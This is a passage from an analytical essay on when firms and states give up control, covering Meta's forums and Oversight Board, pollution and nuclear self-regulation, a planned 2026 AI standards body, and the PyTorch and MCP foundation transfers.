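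Meta has run Community Forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) describes two forums on AI chatbots and agents, which brought together 1,500 people from six countries over two years. Participants read briefing materials, talked in small groups and questioned experts. They were open to various uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed. Siu is the lab's associate director and so has a stake in its work. She presents the forums as a success but names no decision that Meta changed because of them. Her article begins with press reports about Meta's internal rules for its AI, which she takes as a reminder that a small group still sets such rules in private.

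She also announces an industry-wide forum on AI agents, starting in autumn 2025, with companies including Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash. They hope to learn what users want, build trust and eventually develop common standards. A shared forum could make it easier for competitors to adopt an expensive safeguard together, but each company can still ignore the public's advice.

Some problems that Groves and colleagues found have become less serious since 2023. Online platforms make it easier to hold discussions with large groups in several countries, and companies can spread the cost through shared forums, as some interviewees wanted. Companies are also more willing to publicise their participation projects. Outsiders' lack of decision-making power has changed much less, and Siu herself writes that voluntary experiments aren't enough.

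### Praise without power

These cases strengthen the main objection to the reputational argument for sharing power, which is that token participation may earn a company nearly as much praise without giving up any control. Facebook's critics applauded its votes before anyone knew whether a vote could bind the company. Douek finds that people reacted to the Oversight Board in the same way. They were so relieved that someone was doing something that they often didn't examine what it was. She worries that this makes everyone complacent and reduces the pressure for deeper reform, in which case token participation is worse than none.

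The Board's history also contains evidence against the simplest form of the objection. Many people expected a sham, and Douek argues that Meta had to give up some real power to get any of the trust it wanted. Binding rulings and independent members probably helped the Board win over sceptics. But Meta needed to give up power only over individual posts, and it kept control of its rules, its products and the Board's future income. A company may therefore have to give up some real power to be trusted, but it can still choose power it doesn't mind losing.

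One reply from defenders of participation is that companies can publish their commitments in advance, so that everyone can see whether they keep them. Facebook did this in 2009 and kept its promise as written, but its threshold was so high that the promise almost never mattered. The important test is how likely a commitment is to make the company do something it doesn't want to do, which outsiders can often estimate beforehand. The Board's rulings on posts pass this test easily because they regularly go against Meta, while OpenAI's grants fail it because the company never committed to following the results.

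Companies can also accept a duty to explain why they reject advice. Meta's duty to answer the Board has probably led it to accept some recommendations it would otherwise have ignored, and its written answers let outsiders compare what it said with what it did. In September 2026, this comparison showed that the report on Community Notes was missing. But the duty applies only when the Board has made a recommendation, so it gave the Board no chance to object before Meta announced its new policies in January 2025. A company can also satisfy the duty with a vague answer.

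Outside watchdogs can expose token schemes, but exposure must be both likely and expensive to change a company's mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company gains $60 million in goodwill from a scheme that people believe gives outsiders power. Giving them real power would cost it $50 million in unwelcome decisions, so an honest scheme is worth $10 million. A token scheme costs nothing to run, but if a watchdog exposes it, the company loses the goodwill and another $40 million. The honest scheme is then worth more only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the company would lose only the goodwill, the chance has to be above 83%.

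The further penalty may often be small. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed said that five years of bad headlines about the technology industry "didn't affect share price, or revenue". EPIC told the public exactly how Facebook's users had voted in 2012, and Facebook went ahead anyway. A watchdog such as EPIC can speak freely because it doesn't depend on the company, but it usually knows less than a body like the Oversight Board, which gets information from Meta but also needs Meta's money.

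The most hopeful reply is that companies will start by taking advice and share more control once they see that it does them no harm. The Board's powers have grown. At first it could review only posts that Meta had removed, then it gained the right to review posts that Meta had left up, and in 2025 it took on its first case about how Meta disables accounts. Experience may have made these extensions easier for Meta to accept. But Meta has also cut the Board's budget, and Facebook's users lost their votes after less than four years.

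A company could make gradual steps more convincing by committing to the next one in advance. For example, it could promise to make a citizens' assembly's later decisions on a subject binding if it accepts at least 80% of the assembly's advice on that subject for two years. In 2009, Facebook similarly promised users a vote on later changes if its first documents were approved. But it attached the same 30% threshold to those later votes, so they gave users no additional power.

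## Accepting limits now to avoid harsher rules later

Facebook could choose which powers to share because no one else was about to impose that choice. A company that expects a costly law, a large court judgment or a forced break-up has less freedom to choose. It may accept an unwelcome limit to avoid a harsher one, even if it doesn't care about public blame.

In the acceptance condition, the loss an actor avoids is again part of *A*. Suppose a company sees a 30% chance of a law that would cost it $10 billion (the figures are invented). Letting an outside body test its models would cost it $1 billion in delays and lost control, but would halve the chance of the law. The company would avoid an expected loss of $1.5 billion, so it should accept. If the chance of the law were only 15% without the testing, the expected loss avoided would be $750 million, and the company should refuse.

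But a law would cover the whole industry, so each company has a reason to leave the concessions to others. If five companies contribute equally to the 15-point fall in the chance of the law, each company's cooperation saves it only $300 million, much less than the $1 billion cost. All five would gain if they all cooperated, so companies that want to avoid a law often act through an industry body.

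### Just enough restraint to keep a law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) models this bargain for companies that pollute. The companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see that decision and choose whether to organise a campaign for stricter rules. If they do, both sides lobby, and the rules depend on how much each side spends. The companies then produce and sell their goods under whatever rules apply.

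Suppose a campaign would lead to a law requiring 10 units of clean-up. Consumers value each unit at $10 million, and the campaign would cost them $40 million, so they would end up $60 million better off. If the companies clean up 6 units voluntarily, consumers get the same $60 million benefit without a campaign and have no reason to start one. If each unit costs the companies $8 million to clean up, they pay $48 million instead of $80 million and save their own lobbying costs.

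The companies need to clean up less when campaigning is more expensive. If a campaign cost $70 million, cleaning up 3 units would be enough, and at $100 million they would not need to clean up any. If campaigning were very cheap, they might have to clean up so much that they would rather fight the law.

This simple version slightly understates what consumers get. In Maxwell and colleagues' main case, companies that have already cleaned up voluntarily end up cleaning up more in total if consumers campaign anyway, and the campaign costs consumers less. For example, a campaign that started after 7 units of voluntary clean-up might raise the total to 10.5 units and cost $35 million, leaving consumers with $70 million. The companies would therefore have to offer 7 units to prevent it. Both sides would then be better off than if they had fought from the start.

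Companies can prevent a law less often when they act separately, because each wants the others to pay for the clean-up. Maxwell and colleagues therefore think competition law should let companies coordinate on cutting pollution. A joint pause in AI development carries more legal risk, since it also limits what the companies can sell.

Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. US releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. A new law had required factories to report their releases, and the government published the first figures in 1989, which made it easier for campaigners to find out who was polluting. The researchers compared states, using membership of two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a measure of the threat of regulation. Factories released less per dollar of goods in states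 where predicted membership was higher.

They predicted membership from education, voting and other characteristics, because pollution itself might affect who joins. But well-educated states may also have cleaner kinds of factories, and environmentalists can pressure companies as customers as well as voters. The results fit the theory but don't show that fear of regulation caused most of the fall.

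Regulators sometimes reward restraint directly. The Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to join a voluntary programme to cut pollution from 17 chemicals. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators scrutinised participants less, that companies joined partly because they expected this, and that pollution fell in return. A company may therefore gain from restraint even if that restraint doesn't help prevent a new law.

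### Why elites gave votes when they could have promised money

The pollution model assumes that companies can't undo their voluntary clean-up after consumers stop pushing for a law, for instance because they might have built it into their factories. A promise to test AI models thoroughly is much easier to abandon once the threat of a law has passed.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) studies a similar problem among the ruling classes of nineteenth-century Europe. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the rich elite gave votes to people who were likely to tax it because the elite feared revolution and a promise of money wouldn't have prevented one.

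In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years. The elite can pay them in those years, but the poor know it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because it lets a poor majority set taxes every year, and the model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back.

Suppose the elite can afford to pay each poor family 10 a year, and a revolution would make each family better off by 6 a year, or 120 over 20 years (all these figures are invented). If the poor can threaten revolution only one year in five, and the elite pays only when threatened, a family can expect 10 this year and an average of 2 in each of the next 19 years, for a total of 48. It therefore prefers revolution to the promise of money. With the vote, it would get 10 every year, or 200 in total, so it would have no reason to revolt.

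If the poor could threaten a revolution in seven years out of ten, the promise of money would be worth 143, and the elite could keep its power. The break-even point is about 58% of years. A frequent threat therefore makes a transfer of power *less* likely, because the elite will have to keep paying anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the formal statement of their result. Regardless of those details, a promise is hard to believe when only a passing threat enforces it.

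Elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed, because rival factions wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, but they think the threat of revolution was the main reason the poor got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. *Workers of the World, Unite!* reports strong support for this view from European countries between 1820 and 1938, measuring the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries.

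An AI company faces a similar problem after a serious accident. It can offer compensation or more testing while politicians are angry, but they may lose interest before the next model is ready. Politicians who expect this should demand something that lasts, such as an outside body with a veto. If accidents keep happening, the company's promise to keep testing is more believable, because it will soon face the same pressure again.

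The comparison fits AI companies less well in one respect. Nobody could enforce a ruling elite's promises, because the elite controlled the law, but a government can turn a company's promise into a licence condition or a statute if it is willing to. A state that leads in AI is closer to the elite in the model.

### Self-regulation with and without sanctions

The chemical industry's experience shows the risk of relying on promises without enforcement. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted safety and environmental principles called Responsible Care. Their trade association required members to sign up but had no effective penalty for those that did little. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members were reducing pollution more slowly than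 non-members.

That is hard to reconcile with the programme working well, though it doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. Members benefited from the industry's improved image whether or not they improved themselves. Suppose neglecting safety saves one company $5 million and costs the industry $20 million in lost trust. If 100 companies share that loss equally, the one at fault loses only $200,000, so it gains from neglect unless somebody can impose a penalty of more than $4.8 million. Maxwell and colleagues also cite a report that Union Carbide itself had used Responsible Care as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

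Nuclear power companies had more reason to police one another. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO inspects every American nuclear plant and rates how well its owner runs it. Chief executives see one another's ratings, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

Nuclear power companies also share the cost of a disaster. If an accident exhausts the insurance of the plant responsible, American law requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute. The maximum is currently more than $150 million per reactor. An accident anywhere could also turn the public against every plant. A careless company therefore endangers its competitors, which gives them a reason to support tough inspections.

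American reactors ran at an average of about 56% of capacity in 1980 and about 90% in 2002. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but so do new owners, better maintenance and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO's influence also depended partly on the commission, because peer pressure was much more effective once the government had shown that it would shut a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the commission closed it in 1987, after operators were found asleep on duty. INPO then condemned the owner's management in a letter to its board, and the company's top executives left.

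### The AI industry's plan

AI companies became more interested in a shared regulator after the US government began intervening unpredictably. In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of export controls, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a regular process would give them more certainty.

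By mid-July, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulating AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three wanted independent outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

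They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety, with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, but FINRA gets its authority from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Altman published his own plan and also praised Hassabis's.

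Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and experts would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Under the Democracy Levels framework, this change would move the testing body from giving advice to making binding decisions, although its experts would not represent the public.

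The Trump administration considered a similar body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By late September, the companies had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as having no government oversight and no settled enforcement powers.

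The plan covers outside testing before release, rules for reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The Standards Authority would also specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group hadn't decided whether the authority should test models itself, since a centre in the US Commerce Department already does some testing. Membership was also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were expected to fall outside the first round of assessments, though they could be included later if their models become more capable. These details come from The Information's reporting, as summarised by 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

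| Body | What a company risks by breaking the rules | Government power behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Very little | None |
| INPO | A bad rating, higher premiums and pressure from other companies | The nuclear regulator can close a plant |
| FINRA | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it |
| Hassabis's proposed body | Eventually, losing the right to release a model in the US | The federal government would oversee it |
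| The Standards Authority, as of September 2026 | Undecided | None planned |

The three companies call FINRA their model, but the current plan leaves out the government authority that makes FINRA's rules hard to ignore. They could replace some of that authority with contracts. For example, each company might deposit $1 billion that it would forfeit if it released a model that hadn't passed the agreed tests. Until they agree on something like this, the Standards Authority looks more like Responsible Care than INPO.

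It is also hard to tell how much the threat of law explains the plan. The companies carried on after the proposal for a federal regulator stalled, although Maxwell and colleagues' model would predict less restraint at that point. But the White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves before it intervened further, so they may have expected a tougher response if they failed. They may also have wanted to write the rules before anyone else did.

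### How much the companies have to fear

Europe has the clearest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. A 10% chance of that fine has an expected cost of $120 million, which is enough to justify careful testing but probably not permanently giving up control over releases. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a company much more.

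Companies would still have to follow European law, but an American industry body could help them show that they had assessed their models properly, if European regulators trusted the assessments. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would probably be reluctant to accept a body that American companies pay for.

In the United States, new legislation looks like a weaker threat than sudden action by the executive branch. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that government agencies set hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. More dangerous models would need stronger safeguards, independent examiners would work inside the companies, and a company that hid known risks would face legal consequences. These rules would take far more control from companies than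 the Standards Authority would, but they are a threat only if Congress might pass them. By late September Congress was making slow progress, and the White House wasn't pushing for new rules.

The government has shown that it can disrupt a release without a new law. Anthropic had to withdraw two models at short notice, and OpenAI had already made concessions to state attorneys general over its restructuring. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance each year that the government will delay its best model, which would cost the company $5 billion. A predictable review that cost $500 million a year and cut that chance to 5% would save it an expected $750 million a year, for a net gain of $250 million. The company would have a reason to accept the review even if it thought the government's safety concerns were mistaken.

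A company that accepts limits now to avoid harsher rules later loses that benefit if the government reserves the right to intervene anyway. To get the company's consent, the government may have to give up some discretion, for example by promising not to delay a model that passes the review unless new evidence of danger emerges.

### Proving that a company has complied

Even a careful company may face harsh rules if outsiders can't tell it apart from careless ones. Suppose six of ten companies test their models properly, but a regulator can't tell which six, so it makes all ten go through checks that cost each company $50 million. If an independent audit costs $15 million and reduces the cost of the other checks to $10 million, a careful company saves $25 million by volunteering for the audit. Once all six have done so, the regulator knows that the remaining four don't test their models properly.

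Audits work this way only if careless companies can't pass them and careful ones can take part safely. A company may worry that an inspector will copy a model worth billions of dollars or learn trade secrets unrelated to safety. The inspector may worry that the company has altered the results or supplied a different model from the one it sells.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes ways to address both worries. The company can let the inspector run a specified test and see the result without giving access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Cryptographic methods can prove which version of the model was tested and that the company ran exactly the test the inspector requested. After release, similar proofs could show customers that they are using the version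 that passed.

The inspector can still become dangerous by collecting secrets about every company. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to all the leading models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Bluemke and colleagues suggest dividing control so that sensitive tests run only when several parties approve.

In 2023, some of these methods needed a great deal of computing power and lacked general-purpose software. A simpler arrangement, such as Anthropic's embedded evaluators, needs less cryptography but more trust. Proving that a test ran correctly also doesn't show that it was the right test. The science of assessing the most advanced models is not settled, and a certificate can soon become outdated when a system keeps changing.

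Companies can share a lot of information through inspections without giving outsiders a say over releases. But inspections are much weaker evidence if the company decides when they happen. At present, companies generally grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and can refuse it for the next release. A company that wants regulators to believe its results therefore has to give up at least the right to turn inspectors away.

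### Better laws and smaller rivals

Even a well-run industry body may be worse than the law it prevents. In the Council on Foreign Relations article *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and Steele sees a similar danger in letting AI companies pay their own evaluators. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving public representatives a majority on its board, but the representatives' interests can also drift towards the industry's.

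Maxwell and colleagues offer the best reply. In their model, consumers accept voluntary restraint only when it is worth more to them than a campaign, so preventing a law leaves them better off. But this depends on consumers knowing how much companies have really done. In the clean-up example, suppose companies claim 7 units of clean-up but have done only 3. Consumers who believe them don't campaign and get $30 million, half of what a campaign would have brought them. The public can measure toxic releases more easily than the safety of an AI model, so AI companies may find it easier than polluters to prevent a law with restraint that achieves little.

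The model also leaves out people who have no part in the bargain. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez runs a smaller competitor and has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. A rule that seems modest to Google could keep a new company out of the market.

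Exempting less capable models would reduce this burden, and the three chief executives aimed their plans at only the most powerful ones. But an exemption wouldn't settle who sets the threshold. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI control the Standards Authority, they can decide when a growing competitor must start paying for tests and what counts as passing. Developers of open models have a particular reason to worry, because a company can't follow a rule to withdraw an unsafe model once people have downloaded it.

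The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that funding for writing the safety standards come only from outside the industry, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. That would make it harder for large companies to buy favourable rules. Smaller developers could also vote on the standards and pay fees in proportion to their revenue. The large companies would then lose some of the control over their rivals that they may have hoped to gain from the body.

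A government could let the industry try self-regulation while keeping the threat of government regulation that makes it work. Congress might pass a law now that creates a federal regulator in two years unless the Standards Authority has met published conditions, such as testing every leading model and penalising companies that break its rules. The companies would have a reason to make the Authority effective even after public anger had faded, and campaigners wouldn't have to organise again if it failed.

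## Giving up control of a technology so that others will adopt it

A company that accepts outside testing to avoid a harsher law is trying to prevent a loss. Companies also give up control in the hope of making money, because other firms may be reluctant to build on a technology that one company can change whenever it likes. In the acceptance condition, this benefit is part of *sG*, the company's share of the collective gain, rather than *A*.

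### The hold-up problem

Suppose a chipmaker could spend $30 million making its chips work with another company's AI software, and would then earn $50 million from extra sales (the figures are invented). After that, the software's owner could drop support for the chips or demand most of the profit. If the chipmaker sees a 50% chance of losing the extra sales, it expects to earn only $25 million, less than it would spend, so it doesn't invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It also hurts the software's owner, because the software works with fewer chips.

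The two companies could sign a contract, but they can't foresee every dispute in an industry that changes so quickly. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) draws on an economic theory that companies invest too little if they won't have the right to decide what to do when something unforeseen happens.

An owner can reassure potential adopters by transferring the software to a neutral foundation, a non-profit in which several companies share some of the important decisions. If the transfer lowers a chipmaker's estimate of the risk of bad behavior by the owner to 10%, the chipmaker expects to earn $45 million and goes ahead. A promise to behave well might not be enough, since the owner would have a reason to break it once the chipmaker had invested.

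Making the software open source lets anyone copy and modify it, so everyone keeps access, but the owner still decides what goes into the official version that most people use. A chipmaker needs that version to support its particular chips. An app developer has less to fear from the owner's decisions because it needs only the general features, which rarely change much. Yue and Nagle therefore predict that transferring control will attract chipmakers more than app developers.

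The owner has to judge whether a smaller share of a larger market would be worth more than its current share. Suppose it earns half of a $400 million market for products that depend on the software, or $200 million. After a transfer, its share falls to a quarter but the market grows to $1 billion, so it earns $250 million. In the acceptance condition, *C* is the $100 million it loses on the original market, and *sG* is a quarter of the extra $600 million, or $150 million. The owner breaks even if the market reaches $800 million, or a little more once the cost of running the foundation is included.

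The larger market doesn't always make up for the smaller share. IBM's open design for the personal computer let other manufacturers make compatible machines, and the market grew enormously, but IBM kept so little of the profit that it eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo. Yue and Nagle also point out that an owner with less control over a technology's future has less reason to invest in it, so transferring control may move work from one company to others without increasing the total.

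### Why companies donate AI software

*Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) examines 43 donations of AI software made between 2018 and 2022. The donors ranged from startups to technology giants, and they gave the software to two foundations within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Osborne read the donors' pitches and announcements and surveyed the maintainers of 16 projects, meaning the developers who run each project and decide which changes to accept. Osborne also interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

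| Motive | Osborne's category | Respondents who called it important |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting new contributors | Economic | 100% |
| Increasing adoption | Technical | 88% |
| Getting the foundation's help with marketing and other services | Economic | 87% |
| Moving to open governance | Social | 81% |
| Improving the company's reputation | Social | 75% |
| Speeding up development | Technical | 69% |
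| Influencing industry standards | Technical | 63% |

Reputation was a common motive, especially for companies that weren't yet well known in AI, but more respondents wanted contributors and adoption. Most also valued open governance, which Osborne interprets mainly as a means to these ends. The interviews support the hold-up theory to some extent. The maintainer of Ludwig, a machine-learning tool, said companies prefer not to contribute to a project started by a possible competitor. Clients of the consultancy behind another tool, Kedro, had a related worry that the software would go unmaintained if the consultancy's team disappeared.

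Some donations come from developers rather than from corporate strategy. In the questionnaire, 44% of respondents said managers had decided on the donation, 38% said developers had driven it, and 13% said both groups had decided. Ludwig's maintainer wanted his project to survive after he left the company, and Kedro's developers were glad to escape their employer's restrictions on chat software.

These percentages come from very few people. The 44% is seven of 16 respondents, all of them maintainers, who may not know all of their managers' reasons. Osborne also worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor, which probably made its staff and maintainers more willing to take part. Wanting contributors also doesn't guarantee getting them. One maintainer told Osborne that the original inventors still drove every project the maintainer had seen, and another had rejected outsiders' code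 because it wasn't good enough.

### PyTorch

PyTorch is software for building and training neural networks. Meta released it in 2017, and it became the most popular software of its kind among AI researchers. In September 2022 Meta transferred it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation, where Meta shared the governing board with AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia (Meta, *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation*, 2022). PyTorch (2022) gave as a reason for the move that many companies had already made large investments around the software.

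The new board took over business decisions, and the foundation took charge of assets such as the website and the code repository. Technical decisions stayed with the existing maintainers. As late as July 2024, only Meta employees could add changes to the official code, because Meta ran its own products on a linked internal copy. A chipmaker that feared losing support might have worried most about this control over code changes. But the Linux Foundation told Yue and Nagle that companies brought concerns about support for particular chips to the board, so Meta could no longer settle such questions alone.

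Yue and Nagle tracked 4,138 people who contributed code to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023. Their estimates imply that the following percentages of each group were active in a typical month.

| Contributor's employer | April 2020 to March 2022 | April to September 2022, during private talks | October 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Other outside companies | 12% | 12% | 11% |
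| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The chipmakers' activity doubled. Yue and Nagle report a rise of 47%, but they seem to have measured it against the later level instead of the earlier one. They count Google as a chipmaker because nearly all its contributions helped PyTorch run on Google's own chips. Activity by app developers and cloud providers hardly changed, as the hold-up theory predicts. Yue and Nagle estimate that activity across all outside companies rose by about 25%, though the estimated rise after the announcement was too uncertain to rule out chance.

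To check whether ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had made chipmakers more interested in AI software generally, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, a similar tool that Google still controlled. They found no comparable rise there, which is fairly good evidence that the transfer made the difference. The timing is less clear, because much of the rise came before the public announcement. Meta had told some companies about the plan that spring, but Yue and Nagle don't know which ones.

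PyTorch as a whole gained very little, because Meta's activity fell back after a temporary increase. PyTorch Foundation (2023) reported much larger gains, with 39% more code changes and 27% more contributors, but those figures covered only 90 days and had no comparison group. Meta may have given up control because it already planned to invest less, in which case the transfer didn't cause its activity to fall. Several of Osborne's interviewees suspected that Meta wanted to beat TensorFlow by making PyTorch the industry standard, but they worked on other projects, and no PyTorch maintainer answered the questionnaire.

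### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data, such as a company's files. Anthropic released it in November 2024. In December 2025 the company transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had founded within the Linux Foundation.

Eight companies got a seat and full voting rights on the Agentic AI Foundation's board for $350,000 each, according to The Stack. They were the three founders plus Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Companies in the next tier pay $200,000 and can only nominate candidates for a shared seat, according to the foundation's list of membership benefits. The board's chair comes from Amazon.

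The board controls the foundation's budget, recruits members and approves new projects, but it has no authority over the technical direction of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP's maintainers (2025) wrote, "For MCP little changes." Two lead maintainers can veto any technical decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. They are Den Delimarsky, who works for Anthropic, and David Soria Parra, who co-created the protocol. The six core maintainers, who include engineers from Amazon and OpenAI, can vote on proposals but can't override a veto.

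Anthropic has still given up some control. Under the current rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), maintainer posts belong to individuals, not their employers, so a lead maintainer who left Anthropic for a rival could keep the veto. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the rules, but two-thirds of the core maintainers and a Linux Foundation company have to approve them. The Linux Foundation also holds the trademarks. Anthropic therefore can't take MCP back on its own, even though its employees have a lot of influence over it.

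MCP was widely adopted before the transfer. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot already supported it, and developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. Fear of hold-up evidently hadn't stopped Anthropic's main rivals from adopting MCP, perhaps because connecting to an open standard requires much less investment than adapting a chip. The transfer may have mattered more for keeping those rivals than for attracting them, since a rival that distrusted Anthropic could have promoted its own standard.

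Adopters did describe the benefit in terms of hold-up. In the launch announcement by the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), an Amazon executive said that a neutral home would let developers "invest confidently" in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 members by October 2026, up from 49 at its launch. MCP's maintainers (2026) also reported a steady increase in formal proposals to change the standard. But companies were adopting AI agents quickly anyway, and no comparison like the one for TensorFlow shows how much of this growth the transfer caused.

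### Why the leading models are different

Meta and Anthropic both gave away tools that make their main products more valuable. PyTorch's popularity makes it easier for Meta to use other people's research, as Zuckerberg has told shareholders. Every tool that developers connect through MCP makes Claude more useful, though it also helps ChatGPT. Neither company was selling what it gave away, so the value of the lost control, *C*, was small. If a company gave up control of a leading model, *C* could include much of its revenue.

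When Osborne wrote, companies had released models but had never transferred one to a neutral foundation. The PyTorch Foundation has since taken on more projects, but the ones named in Futurum Group's *Can PyTorch Foundation's Multi-Project Strategy Reinvent Open Source AI?* are all tools for training, running or storing models. Letting people download a model doesn't give them a say in how the company develops it. When Meta released Llama 2, for example, it wrote the licence itself and required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse.

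Businesses that build on a closed model face a hold-up problem, because once they depend on the model, its owner can raise the price, change how it behaves or withdraw it. These businesses are more exposed than developers who build apps on PyTorch, who can always keep using the open code. When export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, customers lost access for 18 days. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this helped Chinese developers of downloadable models. But an American foundation that owned the models would have had to obey the same export controls.

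Customers also have cheaper ways to protect themselves than a share of control, such as signing long contracts, using several suppliers or keeping a downloadable model in reserve. The theory behind the hold-up problem gives owners another reason to keep control. Under that theory, control should go to whoever's investment adds the most value, which for a leading model is usually the company that pays to train it. The foundation that hosts MCP collected $2.8 million from its eight largest members, a tiny amount compared with the cost of developing such a model. Osborne suggests that the resources models require may be part of the reason companies haven't donated them.

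A developer that is behind might find the exchange more attractive. Suppose sharing control would lower its profit on each sale by 20%, so that it had to sell 25% more to earn the same total profit. A leader with $40 billion in annual sales would need another $10 billion in sales, while a small developer with $400 million would need only $100 million. If customers were avoiding the small developer because they feared that it would change its terms or abandon its model, a foundation could plausibly bring in that much. Several such developers could also pool their work to compete with the leader.

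A leading company might accept something narrower, such as giving large customers a veto over sudden price rises or the withdrawal of a model they depend on. This would be real power-sharing, but customers would probably use it to keep their services running. If the company discovered that a model was dangerous, the veto could make that model harder to withdraw. Any such agreement would therefore need a safety exception, but customers would have little reason to trust the veto if the company alone could decide when the exception applied.

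## Why a leading state might share power or restrain itself

A leading AI state's reasons for sharing power or restraining itself come mainly from what rival states might do, such as joining the race, refusing to leave it, or attacking before the leader wins. No higher authority can make it share, and it has less need to attract others than a company does, which may win more customers by giving up control of its software.

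### Paying a rival in technology

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, studies when a leading state could keep a rival out of an AI race by sharing technology with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

Their model has two states, a leader and a laggard. Each has some units of ordinary AI knowledge, and the leader starts with more. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 and may produce a discovery, which adds a unit of knowledge. Research may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race, benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Neither state knows how many discoveries this will take. At the end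 of each period, the state that is ahead can give the other any amount of its extra knowledge.

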